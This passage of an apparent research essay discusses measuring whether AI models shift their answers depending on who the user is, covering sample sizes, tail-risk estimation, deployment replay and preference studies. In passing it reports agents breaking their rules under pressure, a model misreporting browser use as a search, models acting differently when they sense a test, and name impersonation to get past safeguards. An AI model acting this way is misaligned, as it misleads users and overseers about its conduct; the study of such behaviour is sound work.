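A shift of the same size in stated confidence is much easier to find. A single confidence figure from Claude had noise of about 4.5 points, so a fall of 1.4 points can be detected with about 160 answers per user. This may help explain why there is better evidence about models' self-reports than about their behaviour.

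Other questions need different numbers of trials. The table assumes the same 10% error rate for ordinary users, an 80% chance of success and 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Trials per group | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a shift, if the true shift is 1.4 points? | 7,600 | 2 |
| Does the shift grow with the stakes, if it doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 points? | 15,700 | 4 |
| Is the shift within a 2-point margin, if there is really none? | 4,700 | 2 |
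| Is the shift within a 2-point margin, if it is really 1.4 points? | 42,000 | 2 |

The last case needs the most trials because the true shift is only 0.6 points from the edge of the margin. A test just large enough to detect the shift would have far too few trials to show that it is within the margin.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, and repeated answers to one question usually are not. If a test collects *m* answers per question and those answers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers carry only as much information as

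*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence models' judgements, 8,387 scores were worth only about 870. There were about 133 scores per item, with a correlation of just 0.066. Even a matched test therefore needs many different tasks more than it needs many repeats, because the shift itself can vary from task to task.

Trends across model versions have the same problem, because there are few versions to compare. According to *GYROval* (2026), comparisons of 11 to 20 models can produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

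### From one answer to a million

One extra wrong answer per hundred adds up to 10,000 in a million consultations, but not every wrong answer does harm. The expected number of people harmed is

*N* × *c* × *d* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of consultations, *c* the share that contain the cue, *d* the extra errors per consultation with the cue, and *h* the chance that an error causes harm. If every consultation contains the cue and one error in a thousand injures someone, a million consultations with *d* = 0.01 injure 10 people.

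The number of wrong answers a shift adds depends heavily on the share *c*. A shift linked to gender could affect about half of all users. If only one user in 100,000 is a recognised AI researcher, a shift of the same size for that group adds about 0.1 wrong answers per million consultations. Those few users may still matter disproportionately, because some of them test models for dangerous behaviour.

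Kondrup and colleagues counted answers that changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, and found that a model's overall score could stay fairly steady while many of its answers flipped. A test should also measure how often answers flip when the same user asks the same question twice, and subtract that rate from the observed flip rate.

### Finding rare but severe errors

Severe errors can be too rare to noticeably change an average. If a cue turns one safe answer in 10,000 into a dangerous one, the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. When a test finds no severe errors in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no severe errors. Detecting that a cue doubles the rate from one to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per group.

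Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a small test misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the team took only its single most predictable answer, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per request.

The team then found a cheaper way to estimate such rates, called importance sampling. They steered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each answer a weight to correct for the steering:

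estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ [*P*(answer, original model) / *P*(answer, unsafe model)] × *H*.

Here *k* is the number of samples, and *H* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives an answer 100 times as often as the original does, that answer counts for one hundredth. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Running it once for each user identity would show whether a cue changes the rate of severe errors, but the method requires access to the model's activations and word probabilities.

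Outsiders can't get that access for most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates similar ones, and repeats this until the answers reach the severity being studied. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth and 20% of the final answers are severe, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The team has tried this only on wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers. The rates are for artificially generated prompts, so they don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

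Replaying real conversations gives more realistic rates. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.

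Replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million. To measure failures this rare, researchers have to search for prompts that cause them and then estimate how common those prompts are.

### Whether stated preferences predict actions

Much of the evidence on named users consists of self-reports, so it matters whether a model's statements predict its actions. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI on five unnamed advanced models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026). They had each model compare every pair in a set of 72 organisations and similar entities, asking which had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, they checked whether the resulting ranking predicted the model's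 behaviour.

The models' stated preferences closely predicted their donation advice. When a user had won $1,000 and asked which of two entities to give it to, the models' choices correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. These high correlations are not very surprising, because asking which entity does the most good is nearly the same as asking which deserves a donation. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, although they had not been asked about refusals.

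The link was much weaker when the model had to do a task well. Slama and colleagues gave the models 9,427 yes/no questions about short passages. The user explained that a correct answer would win prize money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third model showed some evidence of the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship. Before running the study, the team decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence.

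Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model on longer tasks with real tools. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and promised the winnings to one of each model's five most or five least preferred entities. Each model had 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. Even if these attempts were independent and half succeeded, the tests could reliably detect only differences in success rates of at least about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench, so, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge, they can't rule out an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

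Other studies find that a model's statements can be a poor guide to its choices. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), AI agents expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents expressed this commitment in every run, it could not predict which runs would include a violation. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' goals from their decisions and found that all the models struggled to describe those goals accurately.

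Researchers can avoid this problem by making models act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences. This gives some reason to expect preferences to influence newer models more, but the study measured preferences about tasks, not about users.

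The results suggest that an identity shift that changes what a model reports could also change its open-ended advice while barely affecting its performance on well-defined tasks. However, Slama and colleagues varied who would benefit from the answer, not who was asking.

### A decisive design

A decisive experiment would combine what the existing studies did separately. It would use the same identities throughout: recognised safety researchers, other famous people, unknown people with the same employers, and ordinary users who differ in gender, education or nationality. Each group would need enough people to distinguish lasting individual differences from noise.

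Researchers could turn the voucher dilemma into a task with real tool use. An AI agent would look up records, check the rules and issue payments in an isolated copy of a database, and the researchers would count the payments. The payment would cover a meal, a month's rent or an urgent operation, but the structure of the decision would stay the same. Some cases would have a clearly correct answer, so that researchers could count errors, and others would leave room for judgement. In separate runs, the model would only predict what it would do, so that making the prediction couldn't influence the action.

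Let *A* be 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be the level of stakes, from 0 to 2. The analysis could then use

*y* = task + α*A* + β*S* + γ*AS* + noise.

The shift at the lowest stakes is α, and it changes by γ with each higher level of stakes. To test whether the shift grows over longer tasks or further training, researchers could replace *S* with the number of steps in the task or the training checkpoint. They should pick tasks on which the model's decisions are far from unanimous at every level, to leave room for a shift.

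The team would repeat all this on several successive versions of a model, and on checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint it would also record whether attempts that show the shift score better in training, since training could then strengthen the shift. It would register the tasks, margins and analysis in advance so that readers could see which predictions failed. For example, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would predict misbehaviour better than assuming the old model's rates would hold, and their results did not support it.

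The results would count as follows:

- The shift persists if α keeps its sign and its confidence interval excludes zero in successive versions and on new tasks.
- The shift grows if the interval for γ lies entirely on the same side of zero as the shift, and a fresh set of tasks gives the same result.
- The shift is harmless for a given use if the interval for the model's actions lies inside the margin at the highest stakes, in the longest tasks and at the latest checkpoint. This must hold for every group of users, and severe errors must stay below a limit of their own.
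- The question remains open if the interval includes both zero and values outside the margin.

If stated confidence fell by five points but payments stayed within the margin, the shift would be real but limited to self-report. If payments changed more than the model predicted, tests based on self-report would have underestimated the problem.

A model that recognises the experiment as a test may behave differently, so the tasks should come from real use where possible. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, and 5.4% of real ones. Tools are harder to imitate. When OpenAI had another model simulate them, a judge at first mistook the simulated runs for real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. Giving the simulator the original files and records of earlier tool use raised this to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference.

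### Practical obstacles

Short tests are cheap. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 running all 20 models. Testing whether a shift doubles with the stakes, for only one cue and two levels of stakes, would take about 63,000 trials per checkpoint, or 314,000 for five checkpoints. That would cost about $3,000 if each trial is a short exchange at one cent, or $314,000 if each is a long task with tools at one dollar. A team could save money by using short tasks to find the cues with the largest effects, then running long tasks on those cues alone, with new test cases to avoid counting effects that looked large by chance.

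Access is a greater obstacle for outsiders. Companies rarely share checkpoints of their commercial models, and they retire old versions. Checkpoints are available for open models such as OLMo 3, but these may be trained too differently from the largest commercial models for the results to apply to both. Real conversations are also private, though public ones can partly replace them. When OpenAI used public conversations from WildChat instead of its own recent data, the average error of its predictions rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

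Real names raise ethical questions that invented ones do not. A published ranking can give the impression that the people on it earned their treatment. An impersonator could also use it to find which name makes a model more helpful with borderline requests. Zhong and colleagues judged this risk low, partly because impersonation rarely gets past current models' safeguards. Researchers could ask people for permission and publish only group results, but then others could not check the results for individuals, which showed the largest shifts.

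Invented celebrities might avoid part of the problem. Researchers could train two copies of a model on made-up documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. One copy would learn that an invented person is a famous safety researcher, and the other that the same person is a famous chef. Any difference in how the copies treated that person would have to come from what they had learned. But a reputation learned from a few thousand documents may affect a model differently from one built up over years of public writing, so researchers would still need to check the result with some real names.
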